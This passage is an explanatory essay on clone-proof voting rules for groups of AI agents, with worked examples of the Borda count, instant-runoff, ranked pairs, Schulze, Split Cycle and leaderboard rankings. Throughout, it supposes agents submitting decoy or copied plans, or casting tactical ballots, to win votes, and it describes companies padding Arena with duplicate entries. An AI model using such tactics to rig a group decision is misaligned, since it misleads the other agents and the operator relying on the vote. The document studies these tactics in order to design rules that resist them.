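In their system, a model may also submit a new answer after voting has begun, which restarts the voting. If a group using a Borda count allowed this and showed the rankings so far, an agent could see how far behind its plan was and calculate how many decoys it needed. The experiment used a single-choice majority vote, so it provides no direct evidence about either tactic.

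Kaesberg, however, found that changing the information available during a vote, such as by making votes public, had little effect on how well the group performed. The two results are compatible because he measured how often the group was right, while the increase in self-voting concerns whose answer wins. His agents also all ran on the same model, one of two versions of Llama 3, which is now well behind the best systems.

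### Have copies changed the ranking of AI models?

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. Companies advertise their rankings, and investors notice them. Model developers choose which models to enter, so they could submit near-copies.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B is:

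P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of A and B. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the open-source code that fits this model and produces all the site's leaderboards.

The method resembles a Borda count. It fits scores so that each AI model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models has met equally often, a model with a higher score has more expected wins, so the ranking follows the total number of wins. A Borda score is also a total of wins, counted over all ballots and opponents. On Arena, some pairs meet more often than others, so the match is not exact.

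Language models are often trained on human preferences in a similar way. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that the standard method implicitly uses a Borda count, and so is not independent of clones. It also argues that slightly altered versions of one AI model are likely to form a clone set, because a small change is unlikely to make a model rank above a significantly better one.

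In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how copies affect a ranking, using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model they wanted to promote, they looked for the model whose duplication would help it most. They then added ten copies of that model, with the same match results as the original, and recalculated the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven.

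This is the third-proposal method from the previous section, with win rates in place of ballots. A gains on B when someone copies a model that A beats more often than B does.

Fleisig and colleagues also tried a version of the ranking, based on the points used in Nauru, that gives less weight to wins by weaker models. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. As with decoys, the steeper points limited the worst cases but didn't remove the problem.

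They worked only with recorded votes, not on the live site. They found that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, and Arena's main leaderboard now has more than five million votes. They also assumed that each copy would have exactly the same results as its original, whereas a real copy would face new opponents and new voters.

Companies can also benefit from copies by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the live site in which identical copies of a model ended up several places apart. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), Hays, Li and colleagues explain that this can happen because each entry's score depends on a limited sample of votes and the differences at the top are small. The model in first place beat the one in 20th only 58% of the time. A company with two identical entries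 can point to the luckier one, and Hays, Li and colleagues compare this advantage to buying an extra lottery ticket.

If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly normal, the higher-scoring of two identical entries will on average score 0.56 standard errors above the model's true score, and the highest of ten will score 1.54 above it. This advantage shrinks as the number of votes grows, unlike a decoy's advantage in a Borda count. Hays and colleagues prove that copying can give an advantage on Arena even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. With unlimited votes, the copies in their model would all get the same score and the advantage would disappear.

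*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticised Arena for letting companies test models privately before release, so a company could try several variants and publish only the best. The site's operator published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. The confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the data did not show that either was better. But according to Hays and colleagues, the site still did not allow ties in March 2026, so it had to rank one copy above the other. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues wrote that they knew of no leaderboard protected against copied entries.

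Hays and colleagues propose a fix for the lottery-ticket problem. Each company ranks its own entries when it submits them. If an entry scores higher than one the company ranked above it, both receive the lower of the two scores. Suppose a company enters a model and a clone, and ranks the model first. If the clone outscores the model by luck, its score is lowered to the model's. The company's best entry therefore gets the score the model would have had alone, apart from a small effect of the clone's extra matches on the other scores. With this rule, the most that a company can gain by copying shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models.

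A similar rule could help in a vote among agents if voters order identical proposals at random. It would not help against decoys, because an agent that writes a decoy would willingly rank it below the original.

### What would a direct experiment look like?

Leaderboards show that copies can move entries up a Borda-like ranking, but not whether an AI agent would think of writing a copy or whether AI voters would rank it next to the original. An experiment could test both.

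Five agents would each write a plan for a task with a known best solution, and then rank all the plans in a Borda count. The experiment would need at least four conditions:

- Each agent submits one plan.
- Each agent may submit up to three plans, and the instructions say nothing about how the vote works.
- Each agent may submit up to three plans, and the instructions explain the Borda count and ask the agent to get its plan adopted.
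- The experimenters add a decoy of one plan themselves, which would test the voters even if no agent thinks of writing a decoy.

To find captures, the experimenters would delete the extra plans from the ballots and count again. Voters might rank the remaining plans differently if they had never seen the copies, so the experimenters should also rerun some of the votes without them. In another comparison, they should replace the decoy with an unrelated weak plan, to separate the effect of a copy from that of a longer ballot. They should also randomize the order of the plans for each voter, because if voters tend to favour whichever version comes first, a fixed order would turn exact copies into decoys.

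With 300 votes in each condition, a capture rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The experimenters could also recount the same ballots under Nauru's rule and a clone-proof rule with almost no extra work. MALLM could already run most of this experiment, since its agents write answers and rank them. The main change would be to let an agent submit more than one answer.

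## Which voting rules ignore clones, and how?

Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle are clone-proof, although some need care with ties. They use the same ranked ballots as the Borda count, so a group of agents could adopt any of them by changing only the program that counts the votes.

Suppose 12 agents rank four proposals: a₁, a₂, b and c. One agent wrote both a₁ and a₂. Every agent ranks those two next to each other, so they form a clone set.

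| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Without a₂, five agents rank a₁, b, c, four rank b, c, a₁, and three rank c, a₁, b. Plurality elects a₁ with five votes, and the Borda count ends in a tie between a₁ and b at 13 points, with c on 10. With a₂ on the ballot, the a family's five plurality votes split three to two, so b wins with four. Under the Borda count, a₂ breaks the tie in the family's favour, winning with 22 points to 17 each for b and c. Nine of the 12 agents prefer a₂ to a₁, so it isn't a decoy, and it might well be an honest revision.

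Three of the four clone-proof rules use only the head-to-head results. The margin of each result is the number of agents on the winning side minus the number on the losing side.

| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| b beats c | 9 to 3 | 6 |
| a₂ beats a₁ | 9 to 3 | 6 |
| a₁ and a₂ each beat b | 8 to 4 | 4 |
| c beats a₁ and a₂ | 7 to 5 | 2 |

There is no Condorcet winner, with or without a₂, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

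### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting, also known as ranked-choice voting or the single transferable vote, starts by counting first choices. If no option has more than half of them, it eliminates the option with the fewest and moves each of that option's ballots to the ballot's next remaining option. This repeats until one option has a majority.

| Round | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
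| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | – | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | – | 4 | – |

Without a₂, the count would begin at the second row and continue in exactly the same way.

The rule is clone-proof because when a clone is eliminated, its votes go to another clone if any remain. A remaining clone comes next on every ballot the eliminated one held, so no outside option gains a vote. The last clone left therefore has exactly the votes that a single version would have had. Splitting votes among clones also can't get an outside option eliminated too early. An outside option is eliminated only if every remaining clone has at least as many votes as it does, so the clones' combined total must be at least as large too.

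This argument depends on voters ranking all the options. If a ballot has room for only three, a voter who lists three versions of a cannot rank b or c, so the guarantee fails.

Clones can still affect rules that eliminate options in rounds, such as Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score. In *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer give an example with four voters: two rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. Baldwin's rule elects a, but c can win on a tie-break if two versions of a are on the ballot. They prove that, under mild conditions, instant-runoff voting is the only clone-proof rule among those that repeatedly eliminate the lowest scorer under a positional rule.

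Freeman and colleagues think clones matter especially when AI systems vote on plans. In their example, a robot can either put on rain boots and wade through a stream or walk to a bridge. If a planner lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, the vote contains a clone set that nobody created on purpose.

Instant-runoff voting has a serious weakness. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) illustrates it with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the candidates Republican, Democrat, Progressive; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat beats both of the others head-to-head but has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. The Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 votes to 37. Without the Republican in the race, the Democrat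 would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34.

The Republican is not a clone of either opponent, so this result does not violate independence of clones. Still, an agent with a plan in the Progressive's position could have gained by adding a third plan that was nothing like its own. Ranking an option higher on some ballots can also make it lose, because this changes the order in which the other options are eliminated.

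### Ranked pairs

Tideman devised ranked pairs to be clone-proof and to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The count lists the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. The winner is the option that loses none of the accepted results. In the 12-agent vote, this works as follows:

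1. The largest margin is 6, so the count accepts that b beats c and a₂ beats a₁.
2. At a margin of 4, it accepts that a₁ and a₂ both beat b.
3. At a margin of 2, c beats a₁ and a₂. Both results would complete a cycle, since each version of a is already above b, and b is above c. The count rejects them.

The final order is a₂, a₁, b, c. Without a₂, the same steps give a₁, b, c.

Clones make no difference because they have identical margins against every outside option. Any voter who ranks a₁ above b also ranks a₂ above b. Adding a₂ therefore repeats results already on the list, and the count treats each pair of repeated results alike. The only new result is between a₁ and a₂, which affects their order but not the family's position relative to other options. In this vote it makes a₂ the winner, whereas instant-runoff voting elects a₁.

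### What goes wrong when margins are tied?

When two results with the same margin conflict, the order in which they are considered matters. In Tideman's original version, an option is among the winners if it wins under at least one ordering of the tied results. He conjectured that this was clone-proof, but Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven options, two of which are clones.

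In that vote, f and c both beat option a head-to-head, so a can win only if the count rejects both results. It rejects f's win over a if it has already accepted that a beats d, d beats e, e beats b, and b beats f, which puts b low in the ranking. It rejects c's win over a if it has already accepted that a beats b and b beats c, which requires b to be near the top. Since b can't be in both places, a cannot win without b′ on the ballot. Adding b′ makes it possible for a to win, because some orderings of the ties put b near the top and b′ near the bottom, although every voter ranked them side by side.

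Zavist and Tideman settle ties using the ballot of one chosen voter. If several results have the same margin, the count starts with the one involving the option that this voter ranks highest. If that option appears in more than one of them, the count follows the ballot's order of the other options. The ballot also settles any exact tie between two options. Because this procedure is consistent across all comparisons, it can't place an outside option between two clones. Zavist and Tideman prove that ranked pairs with this tie-breaking rule is always clone-proof.

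The drawback is that one voter's ballot has more influence than the others. Choosing that voter at random gives everyone the same chance, but then the same ballots can produce different winners. Choosing at random among the tied options would avoid favouring a voter, but as Tideman points out, it would reward agents for adding clones, because a larger family would be more likely to be picked.

Equal margins are rare in a national election but hard to avoid in a small group of agents. With five voters and strict rankings, every margin is 1, 3 or 5. Four proposals produce six head-to-head results, so at least two must have the same margin. Many of these ties are harmless, as in the 12-agent vote, where none of the tied results conflict. Before the vote, an operator should still decide how ties will be broken, but should not tell the agents beforehand whose ballot will break them.

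### The Schulze method

The Schulze method uses the same margins but compares chains of victories. A path from x to y is a chain in which x beats some option, that option beats the next, and so on until y. A path's strength is its smallest margin. If the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x, x ranks above y.

| Comparison | Strongest path out | Strongest path back |
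|---|---|---|
| a₂ and a₁ | a₂ → a₁, strength 6 | a₁ → b → c → a₂, strength 2 |
| a₂ and b | a₂ → b, strength 4 | b → c → a₂, strength 2 |
| a₂ and c | a₂ → b → c, strength 4 | c → a₂, strength 2 |

So a₂ wins. If a₂ is removed, a₁ wins, because its paths to b and c still have strength 4 and the paths back still have strength 2.

Adding a clone can't create a stronger path between two outside options. If a path goes through a₁ and then a₂ before leaving the clones, it can skip a₁, because the option before a₁ beats both clones by the same margin. Removing a step never weakens a path. The same shortcut works for paths that start or end at a clone, so the strongest paths to and from any given outsider are equally strong for every clone.

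This argument is harder to follow than the one for instant-runoff voting. Berker and colleagues call a rule "obviously" independent of clones if an observer with very little computing power could see, step by step, that a clone is not affecting the count. They prove that instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs meet this standard and that the Schulze method doesn't. The difference could matter because an agent that doesn't trust the guarantee may submit copies anyway, or withdraw a good proposal for fear of splitting the vote.

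The Schulze method is nevertheless the most widely used of the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, which he has kept up to date, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations that used the method in October 2026, with over four million members in total. They include many software projects, such as Debian and Kubernetes, so working code is easy to find. He also gives a way to break ties using randomly chosen ballots while keeping the method clone-proof.

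### Split Cycle

Split Cycle identifies the victory or victories with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards them all at once. An option wins if no remaining victory is against it. With a₂ on the ballot, the 12-agent vote has three cycles. The smallest margin in each is c's victory over either a₁ or a₂, so both victories are discarded. Nothing else defeats a₂, so it wins. Without a₂, there is only one cycle, c's victory over a₁ is discarded, and a₁ wins.

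Holliday and Pacuit show that Split Cycle is closely related to the Schulze method. In Split Cycle, x defeats y only if x beats y directly, by a margin larger than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x. Clones don't change the margin or the strength of that path, so the argument for the Schulze method applies to Split Cycle too.

Split Cycle also stops some options that aren't clones from spoiling a vote, which is its main attraction. If x would win without y, and a majority prefers x to y, then adding y cannot remove x from the set of winners. Neither ranked pairs nor the Schulze method guarantees this. But Split Cycle more often leaves several options undefeated, and the group then needs a tie-break or a second vote.

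The Schulze method is more decisive than Split Cycle partly because of a fault. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with seven candidates and looked at those in which the Schulze method narrowed the field further than Split Cycle did. In more than half of them, the Schulze method had failed to protect some candidate from a newcomer that a majority liked less than that candidate.

### Which familiar rules fail, and in which direction?

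| Rule | Who wins | What copies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first choices | Split the copied option's votes and help its rivals |
| Minimax | The option whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest | Hurt the copied option, once it has three or more versions |
| Copeland | The option with the most head-to-head wins | Help the best version, and also any option that beats the whole family |
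| Kemeny | The top option in the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences | Help an option that beats the copied one |

Minimax is a borderline case because adding a clone leaves every outsider's worst loss unchanged but can make the clones lose to one another. With two versions, at least one doesn't lose to the other, so adding the second can't make the family lose the election. With three, each can lose to another member of the family. Tideman gives an example with 27 voters and three clones that each beat an outsider, z, by 15 votes to 12. The clones also beat one another in a cycle, by margins of 5, 9 and 13. Since z's worst loss is by only 3 votes, z wins, although 15 of the 27 voters rank it last.

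Decoys can't cause this, because everyone agrees which version is best. To exploit minimax, an agent would instead have to write several versions of a rival's plan that divided the voters in the right way.

Schulze describes his method as a slight modification of minimax. He cites simulations in which the two methods produced the same winner in almost 99% of cases, so his method's protection from clones may rarely change the winner in ordinary votes. But the simulations used random elections, not elections in which someone was adding clones.

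Under Copeland, the 12-agent vote without a₂ is a three-way tie, with one win for each option. Adding a₂, a copy of a, gives a₂ and c two wins each and leaves b with one, so b drops out of the tie. Option c benefits simply because it beats both a and a₂.

The Kemeny rule scores every ranking by adding the margins of the results it respects and subtracting those of the results it reverses. With three options in a cycle, the highest-scoring ranking reverses the smallest margin. In the vote without a₂, that is c's victory over a₁ by 2, so a₁ comes first. If an agent adds two copies of c, the margins involving c count three times, which raises b's victory over c from 6 to 18 and c's victory over a₁ from 2 to 6. The smallest margin is now a₁'s victory over b, at 4, so b wins. An agent that favoured b would therefore want to copy a plan that b beats.

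Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This prevents clones from changing the result in some votes but not all. In the database vote, it would have elected A even with B′ on the ballot, because A beat both versions of B head-to-head. The 12-agent vote has no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule gives the same results as the Borda count, and adding a₂ still turns a tie into a victory.

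### Is score voting clone-proof?

In score voting, each voter gives every option a number, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. If voters' scores for A and B don't depend on what else is on the ballot, adding B′ can't change their totals. If B′ gets the same scores as B, it also gets the same total, so it can beat A only if B already does.

However, people often score options relative to one another, and language models may too. Suppose the five agents in the database vote always give their favourite plan 10 and their least favourite 0. Without B′, A beats B by 30 points to 20. If B′ is added and A's three supporters give it 0 and raise B to 5, halfway between the other two, B wins by 35 points to 30. If every voter spaces the scores evenly in this way, score voting is the Borda count on a different scale.

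Voters whose scores reflect the real distances between the plans are harder to exploit. For B to overtake A, A's supporters must give B more than 10/3 points on average. To do so, they must consider B′ worse than B by more than half the amount by which B is worse than A. A pointless extra week might not make B′ bad enough. The agent could add a much worse flaw, but if that led B's two supporters to prefer A to B′, they would give A points too.

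An operator can make the scores independent by having each agent score each proposal in its own conversation, using a fixed list of criteria, without seeing the others. Even then, if scores vary randomly between attempts, ten identical proposals have ten chances of getting a high total by luck. Scoring identical texts only once would help.

Approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as they like, has a similar weakness. Tideman argues that copies do no harm if every voter approves either all of them or none. But if his classmates had approved only their first choices, Michelle and Charlotte would have split the vote as they did under plurality.

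### What does a designer lose by leaving the Borda count?

The main loss is consistency. A voting rule is consistent if, whenever two groups of voters share at least one winner, the winners of their combined vote are exactly the shared ones. The Borda count is consistent because an option's combined score is the sum of its scores in the two groups.

The first group is the 12 agents with a₂ removed from their rankings and the remaining version called a. In a second group of seven agents, four rank a, c, b and three rank c, a, b. In this second group, a beats c four votes to three and has a majority of first choices.

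| Rule | First group | Second group | All 19 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | a and b tie | a | a |
| Instant-runoff | a | a | c |
| Ranked pairs | a | a | c |
| Schulze | a | a | c |
| Split Cycle | a | a | c |

In the combined vote, c beats both a and b by ten votes to nine, so it is the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting eliminates b first, and b's four ballots then give c a ten-to-nine win over a. Under the Borda count, a wins with 24 points to 20 for c and 13 for b.

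Freeman and colleagues cite a theorem by Smith and Young that a voting rule meeting three conditions is consistent exactly when it is a positional scoring rule. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and satisfy a technical condition called continuity. Freeman and colleagues then show that no scoring rule is clone-proof, except a trivial one that gives every place the same number of points. A designer who accepts the three conditions therefore has to choose between consistency and independence of clones.

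The loss matters most if an operator runs agents in batches and keeps only each batch's winner, and less if the operator can combine the underlying votes. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle need only the head-to-head margins, which the operator can add across batches. For 20 proposals, the operator would keep 190 margins per batch, plus a ballot for breaking ties. Instant-runoff voting is less convenient because the operator generally has to keep the full rankings.

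Under the Borda count, an extra ballot can't make its first choice lose to an option it would otherwise have beaten, because the ballot gives its first choice the most points. Holliday and Pacuit point out that under ranked pairs and the Schulze method, new voters who all rank an option first can turn it from a winner into a loser. Under instant-runoff voting, new voters who rank an option last can make it win. Split Cycle avoids both problems.

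Defenders of the Borda count can also appeal to its simplicity. Freeman and colleagues list transparency as a practical requirement for important decisions and say that the Borda count clearly meets it. Anyone can check a total by hand and see how many points each agent contributed. To find out why the Schulze method rejected a plan, a person may have to trace paths through several other plans.

Borda's deeper reason, as Tideman reports it, was that every option a voter ranks below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. This is plausible if the options are distinct and nobody chose them to influence the result. Beating five separate rivals is then some evidence that a plan is good, and a plan that most voters rank second may be a better compromise than one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. But beating five decoys written by a plan's own author is no evidence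 that the plan is good. The argument therefore supports the Borda count much more strongly for a closed list, such as the answers to an exam question, than for proposals that the competing agents write themselves.

A designer could try to keep the Borda count and remove clones before counting. Tideman considers a procedure that finds sets of clones, holds a contest within each set, and deletes all but the winner. He rejects it because a tiny change in the ballots can switch the procedure on or off. In the 12-agent vote, it would delete a₁ and leave a₂ tied with b at 13 points. Now suppose one of the three agents that ranked a₁, a₂, b, c moves b above a₂. The two versions of a are no longer clones, so both stay on the ballot, and a₂ wins by 21 points to 18 even though the agent has ranked it lower.

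## Does cloning ever pay under a clone-proof rule?

A clone-proof rule doesn't have to elect the version of a plan that most voters prefer. In the 12-agent vote, instant-runoff voting elects a₁ even though nine of the agents prefer a₂.

An agent that wrote both versions gains little from this, because either version would have won alone and the agent could have submitted only the one it wanted. An agent that copies somebody else's plan has more to gain. Suppose one agent's proposal, a₂, is on course to win, and another agent submits a₁, which is the same plan except that it gives the follow-up work to a₁'s author. Three agents prefer a₁ and nine prefer a₂, but all 12 rank the two versions next to each other. Instant-runoff voting eliminates a₂ in the first round because only two agents rank it first. The other seven agents that prefer a₂ to a₁ are still supporting b or c at that point, and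 a₁ goes on to win.

### Composition consistency

A rule prevents this if it picks the best clone set and then the best option inside it. This property is called composition consistency. Laffond and colleagues introduced it in 1996, apparently without knowing of Tideman's work, according to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*.

To test a rule f on a profile P, divide the options into groups, each of which is either a clone set or a single option. Then rewrite every ballot as a ranking of the groups. Call these new ballots P*, and write P|K for the original ballots with everything outside group K deleted. The rule is composition-consistent if, for every profile and every such division:

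f(P) = all the winners of f(P|K), for every group K that wins f(P*)

In the 12-agent vote, the groups are {a₁, a₂}, b and c. Instant-runoff voting on the group ballots chooses {a₁, a₂}, and a₂ then beats a₁ by nine votes to three. On the original ballots, instant-runoff voting elects a₁ instead, so it is not composition-consistent. Every composition-consistent rule is clone-proof, but the reverse is not true.

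The Schulze method and Split Cycle both elected a₂ in that vote, but they fail in another, with 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | b, c, a, d |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | a, d, c, b |

Options b and c are clones, and b beats c by eight votes to seven, but both methods declare them tied. b's margin over c is only 1, while the path from c back to b, in which c beats a, a beats d, and d beats b, has a strength of 3.

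This failure is milder than instant-runoff voting's. With only two clones, neither method can elect the less popular one as sole winner. Any path between the clones that runs through other proposals is equally strong in both directions, so either the direct result between the clones decides which one wins, or they tie. An agent that copied another's plan with an unpopular change could at best win the tie-break.

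Ranked pairs is composition-consistent with Zavist and Tideman's tie-breaking rule, which uses one fixed voter's ballot. An operator could avoid favouring that voter by running the count once with each voter as tie-breaker and declaring every resulting winner tied. That version is still clone-proof but not composition-consistent. Choosing the tie-breaking voter at random doesn't solve the problem either.

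*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) lists several other composition-consistent rules, including some variants of the uncovered set. Option x covers option y if x beats y head-to-head and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. In the 12-agent vote, a₂ covers a₁, so the rule picks the right version of a. But it leaves a₂, b and c tied, so the group still has to choose between three plans.

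### Why no equal-voter rule can do this for full rankings

Some votes need to produce a full ranking, for example to draw up a shortlist. A composition-consistent ranking rule would put the groups of clones in order and then replace each group with a ranking of its members. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* proves that no rule that treats all voters alike can always do this.

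A two-ballot example shows why. One agent ranks three plans x, y, z and the other ranks them z, y, x. Both {x, y} and {y, z} are clone sets. In a contest between any two of the plans, each gets one vote, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must return both possible orders.

- If x and y form the group, the tied rankings are x, y, z; y, x, z; z, x, y; and z, y, x.
- If y and z form the group, they are x, y, z; x, z, y; y, z, x; and z, y, x.

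The first list includes y, x, z and the second doesn't, so no rule can satisfy both. The conflict disappears if the group needs only a winner, because all three plans tie either way. Letting one fixed voter break ties also avoids the conflict, but makes votes unequal.

### Repairing the Borda count with a tree

The same paper describes a way to make any rule composition-consistent, provided that the rule treats all options alike. The Borda count qualifies.

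The repair first finds all the clone sets and stores them in a tree. The root holds all the options, and each branch leads to a smaller clone set or a single option. The count starts at the root. At most branching points, the original rule picks a winning branch, treating each branch as one option, and the count continues within that branch.

A branching point needs different treatment if every ballot ranks its branches in the same order or its exact reverse, like x, y, z above, in which case neighbouring branches also form overlapping clone sets. The rule then compares only the first two branches. If the first wins, the count continues there. If the second wins, the count goes to the last branch, because the voters who prefer the second to the first also prefer each later branch to the ones before it. If the two tie, all the branches stay in.

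In the database vote, the root has two branches, A and {B, B′}. Three agents prefer A and two prefer the B branch, so A wins by 3 points to 2, as it did before anyone wrote B′. In the 12-agent vote, the repaired Borda count gives the same tie between a₂ and b as the clone-deleting procedure that Tideman rejected.

If a profile has no clone sets, the repaired rule gives the same result as the original. If the original rule treats voters alike, elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, or always produces a single winner, the repaired version does too.

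The repair is also fast. For n voters and m options, its running time is at most proportional to:

n·m³ + m·g(n, δ)

Here g is the time the original rule takes, and δ is the largest number of branches that the repair has to put to a single ordinary vote. With five agents and 20 proposals, n·m³ is 40,000, which is trivial for a computer. If most of the options are clones, the repair can also help with rules that are too slow for large numbers of options, because it replaces one large vote with several small ones.

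However, the repair can break a rule's monotonicity, the property that ranking a winner higher never makes it lose. Suppose ten agents vote as follows:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, B′, C |
| 3 | B, B′, A, C |
| 1 | B′, C, B, A |

The tenth agent ranks C between B and B′, so there are no clone sets. The repaired rule therefore gives the same result as the plain Borda count, and B wins with 22 points to A's 21. If the tenth agent moves B above C, B and B′ become clones. The repaired rule then treats them as one option, which loses to A by 14 points to 15. B loses because an agent ranked it higher, which can't happen under the plain Borda count.

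For the same reason, the repair can break the guarantee that a voter never gets a worse result by taking part. Weaker versions of both guarantees survive, but they apply only if the change leaves the clone sets as they were. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* justifies these versions by assuming that clone sets reflect real similarities between options, so realistic changes to the ballots won't alter the sets. That assumption is doubtful when one of five agents has a reason to alter the sets.

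### How one ballot can defeat the repair

Suppose the database vote also includes an unrelated plan C. Three agents rank the plans A, B, B′, C, and two rank them B, B′, A, C. B would beat A by 12 points to 11 under the plain Borda count. The repaired Borda count elects A, because A beats the B family by three votes to two.

Now suppose one of B's two supporters submits B, C, B′, A instead. B and B′ are no longer clones, and no other clone set remains, so the points are:

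| Plan | Three ballots: A, B, B′, C | One ballot: B, B′, A, C | One ballot: B, C, B′, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B′ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins by 12 points to 10. The agent that wrote B and B′ could cast this ballot itself. It would still be ranking B first, and if it cares only about B, the order of the other plans doesn't matter to it. An unrelated weak plan separates the pair better than A does, because a ballot of B, A, B′, C gives A two points and produces a tie. The agent could write a weak plan if none had been proposed.

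The rules that are clone-proof without repair are much more robust here. A is the first choice of three of the five agents, so instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle all elect it with either version of the ballot. A repaired Borda count reverts to the plain Borda count as soon as a ballot splits the pair, while these rules still rely on majorities.

A larger electorate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 3,000 agents rank the plans A, B, B′, C and 2,000 rank them B, B′, A, C. The repaired Borda count elects A. If one more agent submits B, C, B′, A, then B wins by 12,003 points to 11,000. This violates a condition that Brandl and Brandt call continuity, which is meant to let a tiny group break a tie but not overturn the result. It requires that if adding the same small group to any number of copies of an electorate always makes p the only winner, p must already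 be among the winners without that group.

The repair also makes the Borda count inconsistent, and consistency was the main reason for keeping it. Before either of B's supporters changed its ballot, the five agents elected A. In a second group of three, two agents rank the plans A, B, B′, C and one ranks them B, C, B′, A. The repaired Borda count elects A in this group too, because B, B′ and C form a clone set that loses to A by two votes to one. But when the operator combines all eight ballots, no clone set remains, and B wins by 19 points to 17.

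Brandl and Brandt prove that, under a few mild conditions including continuity, no rule without a random element is both clone-proof and population-consistent. A better repair therefore could not avoid this conflict altogether. Population consistency is slightly weaker than the consistency described in the previous section, requiring only that an option that wins in two separate groups is also among the winners when the groups vote together.

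They also show that a random rule called maximal lotteries avoids the conflict, and that it is the only rule meeting their conditions that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent. Write M(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The rule gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y:

Σ p(x)·M(x, y) ≥ 0

So on average, voters like an option drawn from this lottery at least as much as any particular alternative. In the 12-agent vote with only one version of a, the probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for c and 1/6 for b. With both versions on the ballot, a₂ gets the whole 1/2 and a₁ gets nothing. However, the group has to accept the result of a draw and needs a way to show that nobody rigged it.

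### When should an option withdraw?

Clones also give agents a reason to withdraw proposals. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Republican Joe Dunne received 86,923 votes and Peter Zimmerman, who ran as an independent after losing the Republican primary, received 95,519. Together they had nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. If either had withdrawn, the other might have won.

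Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) proved in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* that almost every voting rule creates such situations. They call a rule candidate-stable if no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing when all the others run. With three or more candidates, the only candidate-stable rules that always elect a unanimous first choice are dictatorships, in which one voter decides.

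Dutta and colleagues illustrate the problem with three voters, who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The voters first choose between a and b, and then between the winner and c. In the second vote, a would lose to c, but b would beat c. The first voter therefore supports b in the first vote, despite preferring a, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. Candidate c cannot win either way, but its choice to run or withdraw determines whether b or a wins.

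The theorem allows candidates to have any preferences about who else wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* obtains a better result by restricting those preferences. It treats each option as a player that chooses whether to run, and measures the distance between two options by the size of the smallest clone set containing both:

d(x, y) = size of the smallest clone set containing x and y, minus 1

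For this purpose, the full list of options counts as a clone set. In the 12-agent vote, a₁ and a₂ are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance 3 from both b and c. An option does better the closer the winner is to it. Under plurality, b wins if every option runs, but a₁ wins if a₂ withdraws, so a₂ does better by withdrawing.

Under a clone-proof rule, running is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as withdrawing, whatever the others do. Suppose x withdraws and w wins. Let K be the smallest clone set that contains both x and w. If x runs instead, independence of clones guarantees that a member of K still wins. No member of K is further from x than w is, so x loses nothing by running.

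### Making the guarantee obvious

An agent that doesn't believe this guarantee may still withdraw. In 2022, Berker and colleagues proposed a test of obviousness that concerns somebody watching the count. Instant-runoff voting passes because it eliminates one option at a time, while the Schulze method fails because it needs all the path strengths before it can rank the options.

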